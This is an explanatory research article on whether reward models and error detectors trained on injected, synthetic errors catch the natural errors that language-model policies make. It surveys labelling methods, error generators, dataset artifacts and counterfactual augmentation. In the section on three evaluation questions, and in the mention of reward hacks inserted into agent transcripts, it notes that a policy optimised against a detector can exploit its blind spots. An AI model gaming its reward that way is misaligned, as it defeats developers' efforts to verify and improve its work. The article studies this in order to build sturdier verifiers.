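# Do reward models trained on synthetic errors catch the errors that policies actually make?

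## Reward models, synthetic errors and the question of transfer

A reward model takes a task and an attempted answer and outputs a score for the answer's quality. Developers of large language models use this score to choose between answers and to train the model that writes them, which is called the policy. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

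A useful reward model has to score an answer lower when it contains a mistake, so it needs training examples of mistakes with reliable labels. Finding and labeling the mistakes that a policy makes on its own, called natural errors, is slow and often requires experts. Adding mistakes to correct answers on purpose is quick, and whoever adds these synthetic errors knows what is wrong and where. Developers often train on synthetic errors and hope that the reward model will also catch natural ones. A reward model is one kind of detector, a learned system that judges whether an output contains an error. Much of the evidence on transfer comes from other detectors, such as critics that write comments on an answer and classifiers that look for bugs in code.

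### Training a reward model and using its score

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better answer in each pair. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which human annotators or a carefully prompted language model supply the labels and the set of pairs stays fixed during training. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score.

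The training rule goes back to the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. That model gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's share of their combined strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as the exponential of a score, after which the chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a prompt $x$, a better answer $y_c$, a worse answer $y_r$ and a reward model $r_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the loss is

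$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula subtracts the worse answer's score from the better answer's, converts the difference into a probability that the better answer wins, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer's score is higher by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss over all pairs is small.

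Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so classifying an answer as wrong requires choosing a threshold. The loss also depends only on the pairs in the training set. If the worse answer in every pair is a damaged copy of the better one, any feature that separates damaged copies from intact ones will lower the loss, even if it doesn't separate a policy's wrong answers from its right ones.

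Developers use a reward model's score in two ways. The first is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and developers keep the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, but even here a low rate of missed errors can do real harm. Suppose that fifteen of sixteen sampled answers are wrong, and that the reward model misses one wrong answer in twenty, independently each time. The chance that at least one wrong answer passes and competes with the right one is $1-0.95^{15}$, or 54%.

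In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the policy before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula does not include the quality the developer wants, so training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether they are right or wrong.

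### The price of a label

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, because a single score for a long solution does not indicate where it went wrong. In the version that Lambert presents, the model takes the problem, the steps so far and the current step, and returns the probability that the current step is correct. Training compares this probability with a label for that step. To rank whole solutions, a developer can average the step scores, or use the lowest score on the view that a solution is only as good as its worst step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of these models in both of the roles above.

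The approach needs a label for every step, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies getting reliable labels without exhaustive human annotation as its central difficulty. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded each step of 200 solutions that three leading models of the time had produced for olympiad-level problems. Grading the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, including review, or about sixteen minutes a step and two and a half hours a solution. School arithmetic would take far less time to grade, but *Hard2Verify* is a test set, and a training set normally has to be much larger.

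Real software bugs with reliable labels are scarce, so most builders of learned bug detectors had injected bugs into correct programs, according to *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022).

Injecting errors removes most of the work of labelling them. A program, a model or a person alters one step of a correct solution, so the label and location of the error are already known. The method requires a correct solution to start from.

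Another inexpensive method keeps the steps from models' real attempts and automates the labelling. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right final answer becomes that step's label. The label is an estimate, and it measures whether the step can still lead to the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. Injecting errors gives much more certain labels, but Pandit and colleagues point out that injected errors may not represent the ones that models make naturally.

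### Recall depends on whose errors they are

A detector can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. This section calls the first a missed error and the second a false alarm, because the literature uses "false positive" for both. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use it for a wrong answer accepted as correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026) do the same in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that return the reward in training. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on economic theory written with the help of language models, uses "false positive" for a spurious objection to a sound claim and "false negative" for a missed flaw. Papers on bug detection also use the terms this way. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) instead calls accepting a wrong answer a "type-I error" and rejecting a right one a "type-II error".

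Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps also counts as a missed error.

Recall is the share of real errors that a detector flags. It is tempting to treat it as a property of the detector, like its size. It needs a second ingredient, a distribution $q$ over wrong outputs, which fixes what mistakes occur and how often:

$$R_q(D)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\,D \text{ flags } y\,\big].$$

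The recall of a detector $D$ changes with $q$. Zhou and colleagues had fifteen language models judge one another's answers. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, on the same problems. The weaker models' mistakes were often visible on the surface, for instance as self-contradictions, while the stronger models tended to make an early slip and then reason consistently from it. This result shows how much recall can change when only the model making the errors changes. It is not evidence about training on synthetic errors, because Zhou and colleagues prompted the judges and did not train them on such errors.

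The transfer question can now take an exact form. Let $R_{\mathrm{syn}}(D)$ be the detector's recall on synthetic errors and $R_{\pi}(D)$ its recall on on-policy errors, the natural errors of the policy now in training. Transfer is good when

$$R_{\mathrm{syn}}(D)-R_{\pi}(D)$$

is close to zero, and a large positive value means that a test on synthetic errors overstates what the detector will catch. Both figures have to come from the same threshold, and they mean little without the rate of false alarms. A detector that rejects everything has a recall of 1 on any errors whatever, and a difference of zero.

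Precision, the share of flags that point to real errors, also depends on how common errors are. A detector that flags 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones has a precision of 90% when half the outputs are wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong, its precision falls to about 8%, even if the kind of error stays the same.

Razin and colleagues also define a reward model's accuracy relative to a distribution of output pairs, as the share of those pairs that it ranks correctly. They warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any such difference between training data and the data a model is used on.

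### One multiplication, damaged twice

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) use the product 1234 × 5678 as an example in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. Multiplying 1234 by each digit of 5678 and shifting for place value gives 9872, 86380, 740400 and 6170000. Adding these in turn gives 9872 + 86380 = 96252, then 96252 + 740400 = 836652, and finally 836652 + 6170000 = 7006652.

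The last addition has two carries. In the ten-thousands column 3 + 7 makes 10, so 0 stays and 1 moves left. In the next column 8 + 1 and the carried 1 make 10 again, and another 1 moves left to turn the 6 into a 7. Here is the step with two different kinds of damage:

| Last step | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7006652 | Both carries in place |
| Random digit changed | 7006352 | The hundreds digit went from 6 to 3 |
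| Carry dropped | 6906652 | The 1 from 3 + 7 never moved left |

The dropped carry resembles a mistake that models make. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked language models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the sum. Many of the mistakes were failures to carry when a column summed to exactly 10, or carries when it summed to 9. These carry errors and cases where the model shifted one number out of line together made up between 63% and 92% of the mistakes made by three leading models of 2025.

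A crude detector for additions of two numbers could add the two digits in each column and accept the result if every digit equals the last digit of its column's sum or is one higher, to allow for a carry. The correct result passes. The result with the random digit fails because 6 + 0 allows only a 6 or a 7 in the hundreds column, not a 3. The result with the dropped carry passes because each digit matches its column's sum with or without a carry.

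This detector never raises a false alarm. It misses only one of the nine wrong digits that could replace a correct one, so its recall on random single-digit changes is 8/9, or 89%. Its recall on dropped carries is zero. Its recall on an even mixture of the two error types would be 44%, a figure that depends as much on the mixture as on the detector.

An obvious response is to put dropped carries into the training data, as Wu and colleagues did. Half of the errors they injected into addition steps were carries wrongly added or omitted, but the language models they trained on the mixture still recognised natural errors less often than injected ones. A gap in recall can therefore arise because the synthetic set contains the wrong mix of kinds of error, or because the same kinds occur in different circumstances. An injector drops a carry at a random place, while a policy drops one where its computation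 tends to fail.

Natural errors also vary from one policy to the next. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked five small models to multiply numbers without writing out any working. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was off by an even amount 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. Its errors in the highest columns were mostly off by one. The Llama and Gemma models showed no preference for even amounts. If a policy made addition errors that changed a single digit by an even amount, the crude detector would catch every one.

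### Three separate questions

Claims that a detector "works" can rest on three different kinds of evidence.

1. **Does it catch synthetic errors?** Fresh errors from the same injector are enough to find out, and they cost almost nothing. A detector that fails here has not learned its training task. One that succeeds may have learned little more than the column rule above.

2. **Does it catch natural errors?** This takes outputs that a model or a person produced while trying to do the task, with labels from a source other than the detector. It matters whose outputs they are. Good recall on the mistakes of a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one, as the figures of 68% and 17% show.

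3. **Does it still catch them after a policy has been optimised against it?** Training changes the policy and so changes $R_\pi(D)$, and the detector's own scores steer the change. Wrong outputs that it flags earn little and become rarer, while missed errors earn reward, which opens the way to reward hacking, a rise in the trained reward while the intended objective stalls or falls. A recall measured before training need not hold at the end of it. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs, and they recommend measuring both missed errors and false alarms on the policy's own outputs, at the start of training and again at the end.

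## How synthetic errors are made

Methods for making synthetic errors differ in how closely their changes resemble real mistakes. They also differ in how certain the "incorrect" label is, because changing a correct text does not always make it wrong.

The main kinds of synthetic errors range from single words changed blindly to errors that a language model writes on request. People also plant bugs in programs by hand. Researchers have altered one symbolic step of a solution and recomputed the steps after it, or inserted reward hacks into transcripts of AI agents.

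### Random changes to words

The simplest generators need only correct sentences and a vocabulary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Controllable Data Synthesis Method for Grammatical Error Correction*, applied one to English news text. Their program introduces an error at each token (a word or punctuation mark) with a chosen probability, called the error rate. To make an error, it randomly chooses to delete the token, insert a random word to its left, or replace it with a random word. The designer sets the probability of each operation.

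One example is a twenty-token sentence about clinical studies. Corrupting it at an error rate of 10% deleted the word "be" and inserted a stray word, so it now contains "will released at the gathering opening Friday and Overmedicated running".

The program has an exact record of which tokens it changed, but no information about whether the result is ungrammatical. In the same example, at a rate of 30%, it deleted "clinical" from "dozens of clinical studies". The phrase is still grammatical, but the training pair presents the deletion as a mistake to repair.

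Wang and colleagues used these sentences to train a corrector, which rewrites faulty sentences, and then trained it further on real learners' mistakes. Synthetic data with an error rate below 30% did not help. At 10%, the corrector was worse than one trained without synthetic data, probably because it had learned to leave most text unchanged. A rate of 40% worked best, and even rates of 80% or more, which nearly scramble a sentence, helped somewhat.

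In the real data, 29% of errors were missing words, 12% were unnecessary words and 59% were replacements. Of the three uneven mixtures of synthetic errors that the team tried, the one closest to this, with 60% replacements, gave the worst result. The best result came from choosing synthetic errors so that the real and synthetic data together held equal numbers of each type. The mixture with 60% replacements probably did badly because learners replace a word with a related one, such as "mile" for "miles", while the program draws from the whole vocabulary, so its replacements have little in common with theirs. The further training on real mistakes may also have reduced the harm done by the synthetic errors, and a detector trained only on synthetic errors would not have that benefit.

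### Swaps of names, numbers, dates and pronouns

Replacing a word with a random one often breaks the grammar, which makes the error easy to spot. Typed swaps avoid this by using a replacement of the same type. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied typed swaps to reference summaries of news articles in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*. Their program picks a name, number or date in a summary and replaces it with another of the same type from the article. It replaces pronouns with others of the same grammatical case. The team chose these four types after reading 100 summaries written by summarization systems.

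In one article, 100 people fell ill on a cruise ship, 95 of them passengers. The reference summary gives the total for passengers and crew as 100, and the damaged version changes it to 95. The sentence still reads well, and because 95 also appears in the article, a detector can't find the error by checking whether the number occurs there.

The label is fairly reliable, but it is wrong when the two swapped names refer to the same thing. The cruise ship article mentions both the "Centers for Disease Control" and the "CDC", and swapping one for the other would leave a true summary true.

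Cao and colleagues damaged each training summary with probability 0.3, because an earlier study had found factual errors in about 30% of system-generated summaries. This introduced errors into 85,583 of the 287,227 summaries.

Their model was again a corrector, and they counted any edit as a flag. It restored 62% of the damaged test summaries to their exact original wording. Of 503 summaries by real systems, 62 contained an inconsistency, and the corrector fixed 11 of these (18%). The true gap may be wider, since they required an exact match on the synthetic summaries but only a consistent result on the real ones.

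### Generators trained on real mistakes

A developer can train a model to make mistakes instead of writing rules to produce them. The training data are real errors paired with their corrections, and the model learns to turn the corrected sentence into the faulty one. *Wronging a Right* (Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2018) trained a small translation model this way on essays by learners of English, then ran it over correct text, including 8.4 million tokens of Simple Wikipedia. The model turned "At the moment I'm in Spain" into "During the moment I'm in Spain".

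To get labels, they aligned each new sentence with its original and marked the words that differed, along with words that followed a gap. These labels are less certain than those for typed swaps, because the generator can rephrase a sentence without introducing an error. They discarded duplicates and sentences with more than five errors.

Kasewa and colleagues trained a true detector, which marks each word as correct or incorrect. They measured it with an F-score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

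$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

$F_{0.5}$ combines precision and recall, giving precision more weight. The detector trained only on real errors had an $F_{0.5}$ of 48.2 on learners' essays, and adding synthetic errors from all the study's sources raised it to 55.6. On essays from a different collection, which two annotators had marked separately, the score rose from 17.4 to 28.3 against one annotator's marks and from 25.5 to 35.5 against the other's. These gains are on natural errors, but ones made by people rather than policies, and the detector was trained on real errors with or without the synthetic ones.

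The team also mixed 50 generated sentences with 50 real learner sentences and asked an evaluator to pick out the generated ones. They repeated this for three ways of sampling from the generator, and the evaluator's best $F_1$ was 39.39.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the evaluator was supposed to flag a sentence only when confident, and flagging all 100 would have scored 67. In the set that scored 39.39, 81% of the flags were right, but the evaluator caught only 26% of the generated sentences, so a minority were plainly artificial. A trained detector may also use regularities that a person reading 100 sentences would miss. Still, the sampling method whose sentences were hardest to spot, with an $F_1$ of 22.22, also produced the best detectors when the team compared all three methods on the same source text.

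Learned generators can introduce too few errors. This happened with two that Wang, Yang and colleagues built, and their corrector performed worse when trained with an unfiltered sample of the output than with no synthetic data. Removing the sentences with the fewest errors improved the result.

### Errors that a language model writes on request

A developer can ask a large language model for a wrong answer without first collecting mistakes. The prompt in *HaluEval* (2023), a benchmark of false statements by language models, includes a question, background knowledge and the right answer, and instructs the model to write a "hallucinated" answer using a specified method. It also limits the wrong answer to about five words more than the right one.

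*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024) uses data closer to the output of the system whose errors the detector is meant to catch. A model rewrites each of that system's answers into a faithful version and a false one, without a list of error types to follow. Because the same model writes both versions, its general style should be less of a clue to which answers are false than if it rewrote only the wrong ones.

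These methods can produce errors that no rule would produce, but an answer is labeled wrong because the model was told to write a wrong one. The model may write a right answer instead, and when the answer is wrong, there is no record of which words make it wrong.

### Self-Taught Evaluators

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trained a judge on model-written answers. A judge is a language model that reads a task and two answers, writes out its reasoning and names the better answer. It can serve as a reward model.

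A model wrote a normal answer to each of 20,582 instructions taken from real chatbot conversations and categorised as reasoning. The same model then wrote a modified instruction, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and a good answer to that. This second answer became the worse one in the pair because, although fluent and well organised, it answers the wrong question.

The current judge then produced fifteen verdicts on each pair. If any agreed with the intended label, the team kept one of those verdicts and its reasoning as a training example. Otherwise, they dropped the pair. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these examples and repeated the process with the improved judge.

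No person checks the labels, and the agreement test does little to catch wrong ones. A judge that guessed at random would agree with the label at least once in fifteen tries more than 99.99% of the time. The test removes only pairs on which the judge disagrees with the label every time, and these may include correctly labeled pairs whose errors are too subtle for the judge to detect, as well as pairs with wrong labels.

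On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% in five rounds. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0% after four rounds.

| Training of the judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
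| Human-labelled pairs, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The gain in reasoning was small, although every training instruction came from that category. In a separate single-round test, Wang and colleagues used a model's wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. These natural errors raised the reasoning score to 83.0 and the overall score to 79.3, compared with 81.6 and 83.5 for the synthetic pairs. The two sets differ in both their subject and the origin of their errors, so we can't tell from this test which difference matters. On MT-Bench, which compares the judge's choices with people's, agreement rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

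Training on answers that a model was asked to make bad led to a lower RewardBench score (80.7) than training on its answers to a altered version of the question (83.8). Perhaps a model makes more obvious errors when it tries to answer badly than when it tries to answer a similar question well.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Several later papers reused the altered instructions to train judges. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combined such pairs with mathematics problems and trained the judge to plan its evaluation before carrying it out. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on the same data by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applied the cycle of synthetic pairs and self-training to models that also take images.

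Whitehouse and colleagues call all 22,000 of their pairs synthetic, but the worse answer in each of the 5,000 mathematics pairs is a natural error, made by a model trying to solve the problem. On pairs of real model answers to questions with checkable solutions, the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% after training. By far the largest gain, from 73.1% to 86.0%, came on MATH, the dataset that had supplied the natural errors. Gains on the other four benchmarks were between 5 and 7 points. Some of the skill carried over to other natural errors, but because the training data mixed both kinds of pairs, we can't tell how much of it came from the altered instructions.

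By 2026 some of the same researchers at Meta had switched to training judges on the policy's own answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) sampled sixteen answers to each problem from the policy they meant to train, and a stronger model labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. The errors are therefore on-policy, but the labels are only as accurate as the stronger model's judgments. Judges trained this way gave a better reward than judges trained on another model's answers. Both sets of answers contained natural errors, so the comparison does not test synthetic ones.

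*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) also uses model-written answers but checks the labels more strictly. One model takes an existing answer and writes a counterpart meant to get the opposite verdict, bad if the original was good and good if it was bad. A different model then compares the two in both orders, and the pair is kept only if that model picks the intended winner both times. After repeated attempts, about 15% of the items for factual correctness still had no acceptable counterpart, which suggests roughly how often an instruction alone may fail to produce a reliable label. Adding the accepted pairs to the training data raised the judges' average $F_1$ over six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4. The test items came from the same datasets as the training items, so this gain is little evidence of how well the judges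 would catch a new policy's errors.

### Five differences from a policy's own errors

Synthetic datasets can differ from a policy's actual outputs in the types of error they contain, how often each type occurs, and the contexts in which errors occur. They can also have a different ratio of bad outputs to good ones and contain traces left by the generator.

The clearest problem with synthetic errors is that some types are missing. Deleting, inserting and replacing random words rarely produces a sentence with the right words in the wrong order. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a corrector on such data, it improved on most types of error, but its score on word order fell by about 5 points.

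A generator can also produce the right types of error at the wrong frequencies, even when it is trained on real ones. Spelling errors made up 11% of the errors in the learners' essays that Kasewa and colleagues used, but 1% to 4% of the errors in their generated samples. The generator's training data contained only particular misspellings of particular words, and many of those words were rare in the text it later added errors to.

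Synthetic errors also differ from real ones in their context, which is harder to measure. A typed swap puts one wrong number into an otherwise sound summary, but a summarization system tested by Cao and colleagues merged two facts. In the source article, an attack killed 147 people, 142 of them students, and left 19 in critical condition. The system wrote that 147 people, including 142 students, were in critical condition. The corrector treated this as a swapped number and changed 147 to 19, so the summary then put 19 people, including 142 students, in critical condition.

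Precision falls as errors become rarer. Cao and colleagues damaged 30% of their training summaries and about half of their synthetic test set, but only 12% of the real summaries were inconsistent. On the synthetic test, the corrector flagged 95% of damaged summaries and 26% of clean ones, so its precision was 79%. If both rates stayed the same but only 12% of summaries were inconsistent, precision would drop to about 34%.

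Finally, the generator can leave traces unrelated to correctness, such as differences in length. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), the wrong answers in the question-answering part of *HaluEval* average 66 characters, while the clean ones average 14. About 90% of clean answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of wrong ones. Based on length alone, a detector that flagged every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the wrong answers and wrongly flag about 10% of the clean ones.

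*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found a similar weakness with a score based only on the overlap in wording between wrong and reference answers. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. The score's AUROC was 0.98 on *HaluEval* but about 0.5, no better than guessing, on answers that models had generated freely.

One way to check whether detectors rely on traces of the model that generated their training errors is to test them on errors from other models. *HalluPeer* (2026) did this with detectors of false claims in scientific peer reviews. The detectors were trained on one language model's errors, and they performed almost as well on errors from two others. They therefore did not depend on one model's habits, but they could still depend on habits that all three models share, since all three followed the same instructions.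 The paper also tested detectors on 1,161 real reviews, in which annotators had found 20 false claims. The best detector caught all 20 with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, so roughly 7% of its flags would have been correct.

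## What a detector learns from edited pairs

Datasets of synthetic errors usually pair a correct output with a damaged copy of it. Much of the evidence on training with such pairs comes from text classification, where researchers wanted to stop classifiers from relying on dataset artifacts. An artifact is a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data was made, such as the length of the wrong answers in *HaluEval*. The classifiers in these studies judge sentiment or compare two sentences, so the studies are only indirect evidence about reward models.

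### Guessing the label from half the input

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, crowd workers took an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They wrote each hypothesis to fit a label chosen in advance, as a model does when a developer asks it to write a wrong answer.

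In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so the hypothesis by itself should reveal little about the label. The classifier still got 67% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts, it got about 53% right, compared with a baseline of 35%.

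The workers' habits explain this. Negating a caption is an easy way to contradict it. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is common in contradictions, probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long because workers added a reason or a purpose. Entailed ones tended to be short, and some were just the premise with words removed.

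Models that receive both sentences seem to use these cues too. Gururangan and colleagues tested three such models, and the best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The rest may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on artifacts.

Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which makes it a new artifact.

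### Editing examples until the label changes

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples with small edits that change the correct label. The artifacts remain in the data but no longer help predict the label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became one of the "wildest", and the rating went from 3 stars to 8. Workers also edited SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis. Each task started with about 2,500 examples. Revising a review took about five minutes, and the whole study cost $10,778.

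In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. When a worker edits a horror film's review to reverse its verdict, the genre stays the same, so "horror" appears in both the positive and the negative version and no longer predicts either verdict.

A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews got 80% of original test reviews right but only 51% of edited ones, which is close to guessing. When trained only on edited reviews, it got 91% of edited reviews right but only 58% of originals. Training on both brought it to 84% on originals and 87% on edited reviews. BERT, a pretrained language model, depended less on cues specific to one set of reviews. When trained only on originals, it scored 87% on original reviews and 82% on edited ones.

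Kaushik and colleagues also tested the classifiers on reviews from other websites. BERT trained on the mixture got 85.1% of Amazon reviews right, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained on the same number of original reviews. The gain on Yelp was about 4 points. Edited pairs can therefore improve performance on text that nobody has edited, at least when the editors are people and the task is classifying sentiment.

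The edits had an even clearer effect on language inference. A classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 69% on the original test pairs and 15% on pairs with an edited premise, well below the 35% from always choosing the most common label. Editing the premise changes the correct label for the same hypothesis, so a classifier that never receives the premise gives the same answer as before, and any answer that was correct becomes wrong.

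### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used small edits for testing. Experts make a contrast set by editing one test example in a few ways, most of which change the correct label. One of the paper's examples pairs two photographs of dogs with the statement that two similarly coloured dogs stand face to face in one image. Replacing "two" with "three", or "dogs" with "cats", makes the statement false without changing the rest of the example.

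"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets, each set grouping a test example with edited versions of it. In most cases, the people who had built the dataset also made the edits. The paper reports accuracy and consistency, which is the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension with numbers, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 on the original examples to 54.2 on the edited ones, and its consistency was 39%. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and its consistency was 78%.

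The edited examples might simply have been harder, so the researchers also tested one another on four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model has missed a distinction, but passing it shows only that the model handles the edits the experts chose. They did not train models on the same kinds of edit, because a model could then pass by learning regularities in the edits. Developers take this risk when they train a detector on one injector's errors and test it on fresh errors from the same injector.

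A contrast set for an error detector would consist of correct solutions and copies into which an expert had introduced errors. However carefully made, these errors would still be synthetic, so a good result would not show that the detector catches the errors that policies actually make.

### A linear model of edited pairs

Later studies found that counterfactual augmentation helped in some settings and not in others. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small mathematical model to explain why. Each example has a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and two groups of features. For an error detector, $+1$ could mean a correct output and $-1$ a wrong one. Robust features $x_r$ have the same relation to the label in training and in use. Spurious features $x_s$ predict the label in training, but their relation to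 it may change later. In the training data, both are normally distributed around means that follow the label:

$$x_r\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_r,\sigma_r^2 I),\qquad x_s\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_s,\sigma_s^2 I).$$

A linear model predicts $w^\top x$, and training chooses the weights $w$ that give the smallest average squared error. With unlimited data, the solution is $\hat w=\mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ joined into one vector. To get numbers, let every variance be 1 and let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ each have length 1. The covariance matrix is then $I+\mu\mu^\top$, and

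$$\hat w=\frac{\mu}{1+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}=\frac{\mu}{3}.$$

Robust and spurious features get the same weight because nothing in the training data distinguishes them. A model trained on the robust features alone would have the weights $w_{\mathrm{inv}}=[\mu_r/2,\;0]$.

Counterfactual augmentation adds an edited copy $(x+z,\,-y)$ of each example $(x,y)$, where $z$ is called the edit vector. The best edit moves the robust features by $-2y\mu_r$. Their mean goes from $y\mu_r$ to $-y\mu_r$, which is where it should be for the new label. The spurious features don't move, so in the edited copy they still point to the old label. Over originals and copies together, their covariance with the label is

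$$\tfrac12\mu_s-\tfrac12\mu_s=0.$$

Their covariance with the robust features cancels in the same way, so the spurious features get zero weight and training arrives at exactly $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$. This holds even if the editor does not know what the spurious features are.

This works because the edit changes every robust feature. Suppose that it changes only some of them, $x_{r1}$, and leaves the others, $x_{r2}$, as they were. In the edited copies, $x_{r2}$ still points to the old label, just as $x_s$ does, and the same cancellation removes it. A feature that really does indicate the label then looks spurious and gets zero weight. Let $a=\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$. Because $\mu_r$ has length 1, $a$ is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover, and the weights are

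$$\hat w_{\mathrm{inc}}=\Big[\frac{\mu_{r1}}{1+a},\;0,\;0\Big].$$

Joshi and He compare each model with $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ on test data in which the spurious features are pure noise. The error $\ell(w)$ is the average squared difference between the two predictions. Without augmentation it is $1/6$, or 0.167. With incomplete edits, expanding the square gives

$$\ell(\hat w_{\mathrm{inc}})=\frac12+\frac{a}{1+a}-\frac{2a}{1+a}=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

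The same definitions also give the share of test examples that each model would label correctly if it used the sign of its prediction:

| Training data | Error | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| No edited copies | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| Edits cover 0.25 of the robust signal | 0.300 | 69.1% |
| Edits cover 0.8 of the robust signal | 0.056 | 81.4% |
| Edits cover all of the robust signal | 0 | 84.1% |

Edits that cover a quarter of the signal hurt more than they help, while edits that cover four fifths help a lot. The harm and the benefit balance at $a=0.5$, whether we measure the error or the share of correct labels.

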